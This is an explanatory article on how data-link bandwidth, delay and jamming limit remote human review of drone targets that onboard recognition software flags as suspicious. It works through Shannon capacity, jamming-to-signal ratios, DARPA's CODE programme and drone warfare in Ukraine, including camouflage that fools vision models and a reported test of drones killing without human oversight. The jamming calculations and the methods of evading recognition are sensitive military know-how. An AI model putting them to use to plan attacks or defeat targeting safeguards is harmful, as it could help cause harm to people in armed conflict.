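# Data links and jamming as limits on remote human review of suspicious military targets

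## The path of a referral from the machine to a human and back

Military drones carry cameras, and some also carry heat sensors or radar. On many newer models, onboard software searches the sensor data for people, vehicles and weapons, which engineers call automatic target detection and recognition. The software relies on patterns learned from example images, and some scenes fit those patterns badly, such as a truck in odd paint or a rocket launcher that may be an inflatable decoy. One safeguard is to send the picture to a person some distance away and hold any attack until that person answers. This requires a working connection between the drone and the person, which the enemy tries to break in wartime.

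A flagged input is an image or sensor signature that the machine's own checks mark as unfamiliar, inconsistent or possibly deceptive. In a referral, the machine sends that input to a human and waits for an answer before acting on it. The referral travels over a data link, the radio or cable connection between an uncrewed vehicle and its operator. The downlink carries imagery to the operator, and the uplink carries commands and answers to the vehicle. Engineers judge a link by its data rate, the number of bits it delivers per second ("bandwidth" in everyday speech), and by its delay, the time a bit takes to get from one end to the other. The two vary separately, so a link through a high-orbit satellite can deliver sharp video but lag by about a quarter of a second.

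Jamming means transmitting radio energy so that a receiver can no longer recover the wanted signal. It is a form of electronic warfare, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) on the subject defines as military activity that uses electromagnetic energy to control the spectrum and attack an enemy. First-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft whose pilots steer by watching the camera picture, depend heavily on the data link. Matthew Corbett, a US Army officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, notes that the operator essentially drives the explosive into the target, so a jammer that severs the link makes the weapon ineffective.

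A link is lost when the vehicle and operator cannot exchange usable messages in one or both directions. Jamming can cause this, and so can the vehicle's own movement. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, relaying an August 2026 Business Insider report, reports that steep dives and hard manoeuvres sometimes break the satellite connection of the Hornet, a US-made strike drone that Ukraine uses.

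### Why software flags an input

The plainest recent case is the bold black-and-white stripes painted on Russian military trucks. Pictures of them emerged in June 2026, when Ukrainian drones were hunting supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin explains that the stripes push a vehicle "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer looks like the images the software learned from. A detector usually gives each object it finds a confidence score, and its designers can set a threshold below which the weapon may not attack. A striped truck may score below that threshold, according to Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems*.

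Smaller changes can have the same effect. Forest-green paint and the "Z" that Russian forces put on their vehicles are obvious cues for recognition software, and a crew can remove or cover both. In 2023 Russian air bases laid car tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres made it difficult for many computer vision models to identify the object as a plane.

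The setting can also be unfamiliar, even without any deception. Public image collections show mostly civilian streets and traffic, and researchers are still testing how well software trained on them works on a battlefield. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tests ready-made models on military scenes with small and half-hidden objects, and merges cars, buses, tanks and trucks into a single class, "vehicle". This is sensible for the comparison, but it also shows a limit of class labels. A detector that outputs only "vehicle" cannot indicate doubt about whether a launcher is genuine, so a further check has to do that.

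One possible reason to refer a target to a human is that the machine's sensors disagree. Business Standard, citing The War Zone, notes that paint may leave thermal cameras largely unaffected. If the ordinary camera finds no truck where the thermal camera shows a hot engine, that conflict is a reason for a flag. Agreement between sensors is only limited evidence that a target is real, because decoy makers try to fool several kinds of sensor. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* describes models with metal parts that give off the right heat signature, and with rotating antennas and radio emitters to deceive electronic sensors.

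Decoys are the hardest of these cases because they are meant to look normal. Another article from the Modern War Institute argues that cheap attack drones and weapons with automatic recognition have raised the demand for "good enough" decoys of middling quality. A decoy that is good enough gets a high confidence score and raises no flag. Striped paint can cause the opposite error by lowering the score so far that the software reports no object. Neither case starts a referral. Remote review therefore covers only deceptions that the machine's checks partly detect, and a better data link does not change that.

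### Why the question goes to a person

Humphreys told RFE/RL that a human can easily see through the striped paint, but the software would need retraining on thousands of images, and the Russians could then change the pattern. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman says the software steers by comparing camera images with stored examples but does not understand the situation as an operator does. An operator may know from other reports that a launcher fired from a field an hour ago, or that the enemy has been putting inflatable decoys there all week.

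People are much less reliable at identifying good decoys. Army Recognition, a defence news site, cites an August 2022 Washington Post article on Russian forces who mistook decoys for HIMARS, a US-made truck-mounted rocket launcher, and fired Kalibr missiles at them. Viktor Talanov, who makes inflatable military equipment, told Forces News that his products create doubt, especially when their owners move them. UNITED24 Media reports that this uncertainty helps the side using the decoys even when the drone operator correctly suspects a fake. The human reviewer must therefore be able to answer "cannot tell" as well as "real" or "decoy", and the vehicle must have an instruction for that answer.

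### The loop in order

The figures in this example are invented. A drone flies at 28 m/s, about 100 km/h, 10 km from its operator. Its software flags a launcher that may be a decoy. An answer is useful for only 60 seconds after the flag, because by then the launcher may have driven off or the drone may have passed the point from which it can act. The drone covers 1,680 m in that time, but the example treats its distance from the operator as a constant 10 km. It also assumes a single operator with no other tasks.

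After flagging an object, the software packages the evidence. It picks one or more images, compresses them, and adds the object's position, the time and the reason for the flag. Bad packaging can ruin the referral before transmission. For example, if the doubt arose from the thermal image and the software sends only the daylight one, the operator judges the wrong evidence. Each package also needs a label that the operator's answer must include, so that a "yes" cannot be applied to a different vehicle.

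The downlink then has to carry the package 10 km, the step that needs the most bandwidth. In 2018 Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, told the defence journalist Kelsey Atherton that getting the bandwidth to send data back would be an enormous challenge, given congestion and enemy interference. Developers on CODE, a US programme of that period, were told to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second to the human commander, enough for a low-resolution snapshot about every two seconds.

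The picture has to appear on the operator's screen in a form that a busy person can read. OSINTukraine (2025), a personal site that passes on press reports, describes footage from the Pokrovsk area in which the drone interface draws green boxes around possible targets and purple ones around targets it has already recognised, and turns a box red once the operator approves an attack. Those colours mark what the software has found, but for a referral the screen would also have to show why a target is suspicious, or the operator may approve a suspicious launcher as readily as an ordinary one. The operator then decides or asks for a closer look, which repeats the whole exchange and uses up more of the same 60 seconds.

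The operator's answer takes only a few bytes on the uplink, but it has no effect if the drone's receiver cannot recover it. The operator may not learn that the answer was lost, because the drone's confirmation has to come back over the same degraded link.

The drone can act on the operator's answer, by attacking or flying on, only after checking that the answer still fits the scene. The launcher may have moved, or a civilian truck may have pulled up beside it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a larger version of the problem, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the original approval covers the individual tanks. Less can change in a minute than in 20, but if the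 drone's tracking software loses the launcher in that time, the drone can no longer find the target the operator approved.

A referral has eight steps: flag, pack, send down, display, decide, send up, check, and act. If any step fails, the referral fails. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole loop would succeed only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Real failures are not independent, since one jammer may block both directions at once, so this figure only illustrates how quickly small weaknesses add up.

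### The time condition

A loop that works but finishes late has also failed. The condition is:

packing time + downlink time + decision time + uplink time < time for which the answer is useful

In the example, the right-hand side is 60 seconds. Display time counts towards the decision, and the vehicle's last check must also fit within the minute, though onboard software can do it quickly. Distance adds almost nothing to the total, because a radio signal crosses 10 km in about 33 millionths of a second. The downlink time depends on the size of the picture relative to the data rate, and on any interruptions and repeated transmissions.

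If packing takes 1 second, the operator's look 20 and the uplink 1, then 38 of the 60 seconds are left for the downlink. If the operator cannot tell from the first picture and asks for another, the request, the second packing, a second look of 20 seconds and the final answer bring the fixed time to 44 seconds. The two pictures then share the remaining 16 seconds, which gives each one 8 seconds for sending, almost four fifths less than the single picture had.

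Interruptions also use up the time available. If a drone has 38 seconds to send one picture, a jammer that blocks the link for 40 seconds defeats the referral, even if the picture arrives intact afterwards. Corbett describes a drone that, once cut off, flies back towards its operator until the link returns and then reports what it found. His scenario concerns reconnaissance, where a late report on an enemy position can still be useful. In the 38-second example, the drone would need 71 seconds to fly back 2 km, too late for the answer to be useful.

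### Approval and veto

A weapon that carries such software may have a human "in the loop", meaning it does not attack until the operator approves, or "on the loop", meaning it proceeds by itself while the operator watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons matches these phrases to US policy categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, which puts the human in the loop. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input, though in the human-supervised version, an operator on the loop can halt an engagement.

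The hardware often permits either arrangement. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can run a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on whether to engage.

When the link works, the two arrangements may look much alike to the operator. They differ when it fails. If jamming blocks the operator's answer in the example, a drone that needs approval holds its fire, and the launcher escapes if it was real. A drone subject only to a veto attacks, and the operator cannot stop it even after recognising the decoy or seeing civilians next to it.

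A referral in the strict sense always works by approval, since the vehicle waits for an answer. Designers could still build referrals into a supervised weapon, so that it proceeds alone on clear cases and waits for an answer on flagged ones. A US policy, Directive 3000.09, already requires something similar. A system that cannot complete an engagement as its commander and operator intended must break it off or get further operator input. In mid-2026, a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

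In most public accounts of the Russia-Ukraine war, a human approves strikes. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes, and in July 2026 the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) noted that remote operators still fly the battlefield drones. But Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim, which the journal treats as unconfirmed, that Ukrainian forces tested drones near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 which killed Russian soldiers without human oversight once in "Terminator mode". If the claim is true, Ukrainian units have not always required human authorisation, though one trial is weak evidence of their ordinary practice.

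## How much data a link carries and how long a picture takes

An operator can approve or refuse an attack on a flagged target only after the evidence arrives, and on a slow link most of the wait is for the downlink. No radio design can exceed a certain limit on the downlink's data rate, and the mathematician Claude Shannon published the theory behind this limit in 1948.

### Shannon's limit

Shannon described any channel, whether a radio band or a fibre-optic cable, by its bandwidth and its noise, as MIT News explains. Bandwidth here has its strict meaning, the range of frequencies available to the signal, measured in hertz. Noise is anything that disturbs the signal. MathWorld's *Shannon-Hartley Theorem* gives the limit for a channel with random noise spread evenly across the band:

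C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the channel's capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, S is the average signal power at the receiver, and N is the average noise power within the band. The capacity is the bandwidth multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of one plus the signal-to-noise ratio, S/N. The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times 1 must be doubled to reach it, so log₂ 4 is 2.

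Many military voice radios use channels 25 kHz wide. If the signal reaches the receiver with three times the power of the noise, such a channel can carry at most 25,000 × log₂(1 + 3) = 50,000 bits per second (50 kbit/s). Extra power brings smaller and smaller gains. Five times the power raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 3 to 15 but only doubles the limit, to 100 kbit/s. Live video at 5 Mbit/s (5,000 kbit/s) would need a ratio of about 10⁶⁰ in that channel, which no transmitter can supply.

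A wider band raises the data rate limit but also lets in more noise. If the band grows tenfold, to 250 kHz, and the transmitter's power stays the same, the noise also grows tenfold. The signal-to-noise ratio falls to 0.3, and the limit rises only from 50 to about 95 kbit/s. At the same distance, this transmitter cannot exceed about 108 kbit/s, however wide the band. Live video therefore needs a stronger signal as well as a wider band. At the original ratio of 3, it needs 100 times the signal power and 100 times the bandwidth.

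Real radios send data more slowly than Shannon's limit allows. They add redundant bits to each message so the receiver can correct errors, and a noisier channel needs more of them. The crudest method is to send everything three times. MIT News calls this a terrible code because it cuts the rate by two thirds and still fails if two errors fall in the wrong places. Better codes took decades to find. A telephone line 4 kHz wide, with a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, has a limit of about 27 kbit/s, yet for years modems could not exceed 9.6 kbit/s. Engineers raised that by 25% in the early 1980s with new error-correcting codes, but codes that come close to the limit arrived only in the 1990s.

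Longer codes get closer to the limit, but the receiver has to wait for a whole block before decoding any of it. This delay hardly matters for a referral, since a block of 2,000 bits takes 0.04 seconds at 50 kbit/s. Abrupt failure is a more serious drawback of running a link near its limit. When the noise rises above the level the designers allowed for, errors multiply quickly. Unless the radios switch to a slower rate, the operator may go from a clean picture to no picture with little warning.

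### Distance, terrain and antennas

In open air, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance. If the 25 kHz channel's ratio of 3 applies at 10 km, the ratio at 20 km is 0.75 and the limit drops to about 20 kbit/s. At 100 km the limit is about 1 kbit/s, which is enough for text but far too little for pictures. Halving the distance to 5 km raises the limit only to about 93 kbit/s.

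Hills, buildings, trees and the curve of the Earth weaken the signal further or block it. A drone flying at 100 m drops below the radio horizon of a ground-level antenna after roughly 40 km. It can climb to restore the link, but enemy air defences may then find it more easily. A second drone can also relay the signal.

A directional antenna recovers some of the loss. If the operator's antenna collects ten times as much power from the drone's direction, the link keeps the same signal strength at about 3.2 times the distance. The operator's antenna must stay pointed at the drone. The drone's own antenna is usually small and radiates in many directions. In a steep turn, the airframe may come between this antenna and the operator.

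A link with several antennas at each end can also carry separate streams of data at once. According to IEEE's *Channel capacity*, capacity then grows roughly in proportion to the number of antennas at the end that has fewer, if the surroundings scatter the signal richly. City streets do this, but a drone over open fields has fewer reflections to use, so it probably gains less.

Signal strength also varies from moment to moment, which engineers call fading. IEEE distinguishes capacity averaged over these variations from "outage capacity", which is used for slow fading, when a link may stay weak for a long time. The average can be misleading for a referral, because a link that averages 50 kbit/s may still carry no data for the whole minute in which an answer is useful.

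### Published rates for video

3GPP (2023), the body that writes standards for civil mobile networks, sets performance requirements for uncrewed aircraft that provide a useful benchmark for live video. iTecSpec's *Performance requirements* lists the required data rates as 4 Mbit/s for 720p video, a modest high-definition format, and 9 Mbit/s for the sharper 1080p. A drone that sends no video needs only 0.06 Mbit/s. The standard allows a delay of 100 milliseconds for video and one second for periodic still photographs.

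Military satellite links can carry video when nobody interferes with them. Atherton calls it a logistical triumph that pilots in Nevada could directly control drones on the other side of the world. By civilian standards, high-definition video on such a link takes several megabits per second. But satellite data rates vary enormously with the equipment. A large drone with a steerable dish can send video, while a small terminal with a simple antenna may send only a few kilobits per second.

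Narrowband tactical radios, which soldiers use mainly for voice and short messages, are among the slowest links. Even when the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, Shannon's limit for a 25 kHz channel is about 166 kbit/s, and a working radio delivers less. Such a radio can carry a referral only if the vehicle sends something much smaller than video.

### Sending time

The time to send a message is its size divided by the data rate:

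sending time = size / rate

Storage sizes are usually given in bytes and data rates in bits per second, and one byte is eight bits. A 3 MB photograph therefore contains 24 million bits and takes 480 seconds to send at 50 kbit/s. The table gives transmission times for four kinds of evidence, first for a drone with the whole link to itself, then for one of ten drones sharing the link equally, and finally for a link fast enough for live video. The times exclude interruptions, repeated transmissions and the extra bits for addresses and error correction.

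| Evidence | Size | 50 kbit/s | 5 kbit/s (one of ten drones) | 5 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full still photograph | 3 MB | 480 s | 4,800 s | 4.8 s |
| Reduced frame | 100 kB | 16 s | 160 s | 0.16 s |
| Crop around the target | 12.5 kB | 2 s | 20 s | 0.02 s |
| Text report | 200 bytes | 0.03 s | 0.3 s | 0.0003 s |

Live video at 5 Mbit/s needs 100 times the rate of the 50 kbit/s link, so one second of it would take 100 seconds to send. The full photograph would also take far longer to send than the 38 seconds that the earlier example leaves for the downlink.

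The reduced frame arrives with 22 seconds to spare. But if 50 kbit/s were the raw rate and the radio sent every bit three times, the frame would take 48 seconds and arrive too late. Doubling the distance to 20 km would lower the limit to about 20 kbit/s, and the frame would take about 40 seconds, which is also slightly too late.

If the operator needs a second look, the two rounds leave only 16 seconds to send both pictures. Two reduced frames take 32 seconds, and two crops take 4. The operator therefore has time to ask for another picture only if the drone sends a crop first, and must otherwise decide after one round.

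### Ten aircraft on one link

Aircraft that share a radio channel must divide it, either by taking turns or by using separate parts of the band. With equal shares, each of ten drones gets 5 kbit/s. At that rate, the reduced frame takes 160 seconds to send, which is too long for the 60-second window. One crop takes 20 seconds and fits, but there isn't time for a second. In this example, up to 19 aircraft can share the link and each send one crop within the 38 seconds available for sending, but only two can each send a reduced frame in that time.

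Dividing the link equally among the ten drones wastes capacity if most of them have nothing to report. If the link instead gives its full rate to whichever drone has a flagged input, that drone's crop arrives in 2 seconds. Sending the crops one at a time is also better when all ten drones flag something at once. The first crop arrives 2 seconds after packing and the tenth after 20, whereas with equal shares all ten arrive after 20 seconds.

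The order in which the crops arrive matters because one operator has to look at them all. If each look takes 20 seconds, an operator who receives the crops one after another can return two answers within the minute. If the crops share the link equally, the first does not appear until 21 seconds in, and the operator can return only one answer. Even with an instantaneous link, the operator could not return a third. Once the pictures are small enough, the limit is the number of operators, and a higher data rate does not help.

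### DARPA's CODE programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, designed a system for a link this slow in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme. CODE aimed to let existing drones work in teams despite jamming and poor communications. It ran from 2014 to 2019, so it shows what designers assumed then but is weak evidence about current equipment. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014) reported three planned phases with budgets of $14.3 million, $15 million and $25 million. In a 2015 notice to industry, *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)*, DARPA complained that existing drones depended heavily on large crews.

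Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reports the 50 kbit/s planning limit in *Army of None* (2018), citing the programme's technical specifications. He compares it to a dial-up modem of about 1997. He estimates that a useful snapshot of a military object and its surroundings takes 10 to 20 kB, which the link could send every two to three seconds (1.6 seconds for 10 kB and 3.2 seconds for 20 kB).

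Scharre argues that an untrained person can recognise trucks or military vehicles in such a snapshot, though telling a launcher from a good decoy is harder. His estimate also assumes that the whole link carries one picture at a time. He describes a DARPA video from May 2016 in which one operator commands four groups of two to four aircraft. If 16 aircraft had to split 50 kbit/s equally, each would take 32 seconds to send a 12.5 kB picture. Scharre does not say whether the limit applied to each aircraft or to the whole team.

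The same video shows how CODE could use the snapshots. The operator sends one group to search an area for anti-aircraft weapons and destroy them. As the aircraft find suspected targets, they propose a label for each, and the operator confirms it, which does not authorise an attack. The group then proposes a strike on a target it identifies with 90% confidence as an SA-12 air defence missile system, and includes a photograph. A diagram shows the area of expected damage, with a hospital just outside it. The operator approves the strike by clicking "Yes". This is close to a referral, except that the aircraft refer every target to the operator, not only suspicious ones.

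CODE did not always require that click. Scharre describes another video in which a team attacks an unexpected high-priority target while a human commander only supervises. DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps* (2016) explains that, depending on rules set before the mission, the software could carry out a new plan directly or wait for the commander's approval. A slow link made human approval possible, but the people who set those rules decided whether to require it.

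Bradford Tousley, who ran the DARPA office responsible for CODE, told Scharre that commanders would still want "some low data rate" to keep a person involved, even in intense fighting. He added that jamming a 1,000-mile link is very different from jamming a link between two missiles flying 300 m apart. By the inverse-square law alone, the receiver on the short link gets almost 29 million times as much power from the same transmitter. Aircraft in a team can therefore exchange much more data with each other than with a distant commander. DARPA's 2015 notice lists views from several angles and several types of sensor as a way to improve target identification. For a suspected decoy, the team could compare its pictures locally and use the slow downlink to send the most informative one.

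### The tests of 2018 and 2019

DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones stood in for strike aircraft against simulated air defences. A human commander supervised them at first. When communications degraded or failed, the aircraft kept pursuing the mission plan's goals without live human direction. In scenarios without communications or GPS, they searched for and engaged both planned targets and targets that appeared during the mission.

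DARPA (2019) reports that in the final demonstration, in February 2019, six RQ-23 Tigershark drones flew with as many as 14 virtual aircraft, and that the team ran it four times with virtual targets and threats. Earlier drones returned to their last programmed mission when they lost contact with their operators, but the CODE aircraft shared information and adapted to new targets together, even with communications offline.

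These results are good evidence that a team of drones could keep operating without its commander, but much weaker evidence that a commander could review targets remotely. Neither announcement gives the number of pictures that reached the commander, the time the commander took to answer, or the number of targets the aircraft misidentified. In the runs without communications, no human could have reviewed a new target.

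The Tigersharks also had only about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for. DARPA scaled the virtual threats to match, but a picture takes the same time to send however fast the aircraft flies. In the 16 seconds it takes to send a reduced frame at 50 kbit/s, a drone flying at 28 m/s covers about 450 m. One flying ten times as fast covers 4.5 km and may already have passed the target.

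### After CODE

The US Navy's Naval Air Systems Command took over the CODE software when DARPA's part ended in 2019. The drone maker General Atomics Aeronautical Systems announced that its jet-powered Avenger had flown with CODE on 28 October 2020 (GA-ASI, 2020). *DARPA CODE Autonomy Engine Demonstrated on Avenger UAS* (Ball, 2020) reports that the software controlled the aircraft's manoeuvres for more than two hours without a human pilot's input. The aircraft used a networked military radio and practised air-to-air targeting, so the flight did not test whether a person could judge doubtful ground targets. Seapower reports another Avenger flight in which CODE software helped connect an AI agent to an infrared sensor, and describes it as a step towards collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its piloted fighters.

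The communications have changed since CODE began. GA-ASI (2026) describes a test on 24 February 2026 in which an Avenger, standing in for one of those jets, used a military data link through low-orbit satellites. The delay is shorter because these satellites are much closer than high-orbit ones, but the data rate still depends on the aircraft's antenna and on how many users share the satellite. CODE had a planning rate of 50 kbit/s, but equivalent public figures for the programmes of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a flagged picture from one of these newer aircraft would take to reach its operator.

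## How jamming breaks a link, and what it did to drones in Ukraine

The calculations so far include only natural noise. A jammer adds noise in the band the signal uses, which lowers Shannon's limit even though the transmitter keeps working normally.

### Jamming works at the receiver

GlobalSpec's *EW 102*, an extract from a textbook on electronic warfare, explains that a jammer can only attack a receiver. A two-way data link has a receiver at each end, often many kilometres apart. A jamming signal has to reach the downlink receiver at the operator's station to block the drone's pictures, and the uplink receiver on the drone to block the operator's answer.

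On most missions the drone is more exposed to jamming than its operator. It flies away from the operator and towards the enemy, so it receives a weak signal from the operator and strong jamming from nearby. Its height also exposes it, because a jammer, like a radio, needs a line of sight to the receiver (Warrington, 2022, *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*). A drone at 100 m may be in view of a jammer that a ridge hides from the operator's antenna.

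### The jamming-to-signal ratio

The jamming-to-signal ratio, or J/S, is the jammer's power divided by the wanted signal's power, both measured at the receiver. Engineers usually give it in decibels (dB). A ratio of 1 is 0 dB, each tenfold increase adds 10 dB, and each doubling adds about 3 dB. Above 0 dB, the jamming is stronger than the signal.

In free space, both signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the jammer and the sender have equal antennas, the ratio is:

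J/S = (jammer power / sender power) × (sender distance / jammer distance)²

Both distances are measured to the receiver being jammed. Teaching slides in the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* give the inverse ratio, signal to jamming, and add a term for each antenna. Because the distances are squared, halving a jammer's distance has the same effect as quadrupling its power. A jammer at the operator's distance from the drone would need 400 times as much power to match one 20 times closer.

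The sender can use the same rule by moving closer to the receiver, which engineers call burning through the jamming. In Warrington's example, a jammer 4 km from a receiver overpowers a transmitter 3 km away by about 3 dB. The transmitter matches the jammer if it moves to 2.5 km from the receiver. If the jammer then moves to 3 km, the transmitter has to come within 1.9 km. This is unattractive for a drone crew because it usually means driving towards the front.

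### Processing gain

A receiver can recover a signal much weaker than the jamming if the sender spreads the message over a far wider band of frequencies than the message needs. The sender combines each bit with a fast, random-looking code that the receiver also holds. The receiver uses the code to reverse the spreading, which returns the message to a narrow band but leaves the jamming spread across the wide one. It then filters out everything outside the narrow band, including most of the jamming.

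Another extract from GlobalSpec's *EW 102* calls this advantage the processing gain. It is roughly the width of the band divided by the data rate, so sending data more slowly over the same band gives more protection. Typical gains run from 10 to 60 dB, according to *An Introduction to Spread-Spectrum Communications*, a tutorial from the chip maker Analog Devices.

Spreading a signal over a wider band helps protect it from jamming because a jammer has limited power. To cover a band ten times as wide, the jammer must transmit ten times the power or accept a tenth of the effect at each frequency. Spreading doesn't protect the signal from natural noise, because a wider band lets in more of it.

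After the receiver has removed most of the jamming, the signal must still be stronger than what remains. Chen (2018), in *Digital Communications*, a set of university lecture slides, puts the requirement at 10.5 dB for an error rate of one bit in a million on a simple link without error-correcting codes. Subtracting this requirement from the processing gain gives the jamming margin, the highest J/S at which the link still works. GlobalSpec also subtracts equipment losses.

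An exercise in the Academy's slides illustrates a positive margin with a missile that steers by radio commands and needs a signal-to-jamming ratio of only 0.06. The commands therefore get through even when the jamming is 16 times as strong as the signal.

### The referral under jamming

The drone in the running example is 10 km from its operator and has flagged a launcher that may be a decoy. Suppose a jammer near the launcher is 500 m from the drone and 10 km from the operator. The jammer, the drone and the operator's station transmit with equal power. The link spreads every message over a band 8 MHz wide, needs 10 dB after processing gain, and has no equipment losses.

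At the drone, J/S is (10 / 0.5)² = 400, or 26 dB. At the operator's station, the drone and the jammer are equally far away, so J/S is 1, or 0 dB. The table compares these values with the jamming margin for each kind of message. In its last row, the jammer is 100 m from the drone, so J/S there is (10 / 0.1)² = 10,000, or 40 dB.

| Message | Data rate | Processing gain | Jamming margin | J/S at the receiver | Result |
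|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live video to the operator | 5 Mbit/s | 2 dB | −8 dB | 0 dB | Fails |
| Still pictures to the operator | 50 kbit/s | 22 dB | 12 dB | 0 dB | Arrive |
| Answer to the drone, jammer at 500 m | 1 kbit/s | 39 dB | 29 dB | 26 dB | Just arrives |
| Answer to the drone, jammer at 100 m | 1 kbit/s | 39 dB | 29 dB | 40 dB | Fails |

When the drone is 100 m from the jammer, the operator receives its picture of the launcher, but the drone does not receive the operator's answer. The answer fails even though it is a much smaller message than the picture, because its receiver is on the drone, close to the jammer. It starts to get through at about 350 m from the jammer.

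That distance shortens the time available for an answer. Suppose the drone flags the launcher from 1,680 m, the distance it flies in the 60 seconds during which an answer is useful. If the jammer is beside the launcher and the drone flies straight at them, it comes within 350 m after about 47 seconds and can no longer receive an answer. Packing, one look by the operator and the uplink take 22 seconds, which leaves 25 for the downlink. That is still enough for a reduced frame, which takes 16 seconds. There is no longer time for a second look, because two rounds with small crops take 48 seconds and the final answer arrives less than a second too late. A drone that can circle farther out while it waits avoids this problem.

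Sending the reply more slowly could also work. A 10-byte reply takes 0.08 seconds at 1 kbit/s and 1.6 seconds at 50 bits per second, but the slower rate raises the processing gain to 52 dB, and the reply gets through at 100 m. Pictures have too many bits for this, since a 12.5 kB crop would take 33 minutes at 50 bits per second. Even a short reply is difficult in practice, because the receiver must keep its copy of the code exactly in step with the sender's while the jamming continues.

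### Losing one direction

Warrington writes that a jammed link may pass messages both ways, one way or not at all. He ranks one-way traffic as the second-best result for the jammer, after no traffic at all. Losing either direction defeats a referral, which needs both, but it matters a good deal which one fails.

If only the uplink fails, the operator can still see the launcher and judge it, but the drone receives nothing. It cannot tell whether jamming blocked an approval or a refusal, or whether the operator is still looking. It can only wait until its time limit expires and then follow a stored instruction. The operator knows more, because the drone can report over the downlink that no answer has arrived.

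If only the downlink fails, the operator has no picture but can still send commands. The station can signal that nothing arrived, and the drone can then send a smaller picture. The operator can also order the drone to hold fire or turn back, since a refusal requires no evidence. Approving an attack without a picture would not count as review, because approval requires evidence.

The downlink fails first when the jammer is close to the operator. If the jammer in the example stood 500 m from the station and 10 km from the drone, J/S would be 26 dB at the station and 0 dB at the drone. Still pictures would not reach the operator, but the operator's answers would easily reach the drone. An enemy jammer on the ground seldom gets that close to a drone crew, but a friendly one easily can.

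Some attacks replace messages instead of blocking them. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists forged messages and attempts to take over the drone as types of jamming. When a drone refers a target to a human, a forged approval is more dangerous than no answer, so the drone must be able to verify that an answer came from its own operator.

### Simplifications in the example

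A jammer that runs off a vehicle or a generator can be much stronger than a small drone's transmitter, not equal to it as assumed so far. Ten times the power would add 10 dB of jamming at both receivers. The still picture would get through with 2 dB to spare, but the answer would not reach a drone within about 1.1 km of the jammer. A drone flying straight at the launcher would come within that distance after 20 seconds. Packing the picture, looking at it and answering take 22 seconds, not counting the downlink, so no referral could finish in time.

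The example also assumes that every station has the same antenna. If the operator's station instead uses a directional antenna that makes its signal towards the drone ten times stronger, the J/S at the drone falls by 10 dB. The antenna does almost nothing for the downlink, because a jammer 500 m from the drone lies within 3 degrees of it as seen from the station, so the antenna collects ten times as much jamming along with ten times as much signal.

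Free-space loss is a fair assumption for a drone well above the ground. Near the ground, reflections make signals weaken faster, and Warrington uses a standard formula in which power falls with the fourth power of distance. If that formula held for both paths and the antenna heights were equal, J/S at the drone would be 52 dB instead of 26, and the answer would fail at 500 m. But Warrington notes that free-space loss still applies at short range, up to about a kilometre for low antennas at the frequencies he considers. The jammer's signal might therefore follow the free-space rule while the operator's follows the fourth-power rule, which would put J/S between the two figures. J/S moves towards the higher figure when a drone descends to look more closely at a suspected decoy.

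The 10 dB requirement applies to a link without error-correcting codes, and good codes reduce it considerably. When the signal and jamming are equally strong, Shannon's limit for an 8 MHz band is 8 Mbit/s, so live video at 5 Mbit/s could in principle get through. At the drone, with the jammer 100 m away, the limit is only about 1.15 kbit/s, so an answer at 1 kbit/s would need a nearly perfect radio. Textbooks count the gain differently. Chen's convention adds 3 dB to each margin, which changes none of the results in the table.

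Finally, the example treats jamming as steady noise. Chen shows that if a spread signal has no error correction, jamming it in short bursts can do far more damage than steady noise of the same average power, with a difference of up to 40 dB at one error in a million. Codes that distribute each piece of information over time recover much of that loss.

### Radio links at the front

Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, calls the unreliable radio link by far the greatest obstacle to using FPV drones successfully. He is a former Slovak army officer who served for six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. His team's drones used unencrypted analogue signals. One link carried the pilot's commands, and another carried video to the pilot's goggles. Ordinary analogue video has no spreading code, so it has none of the processing gain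 in the table.

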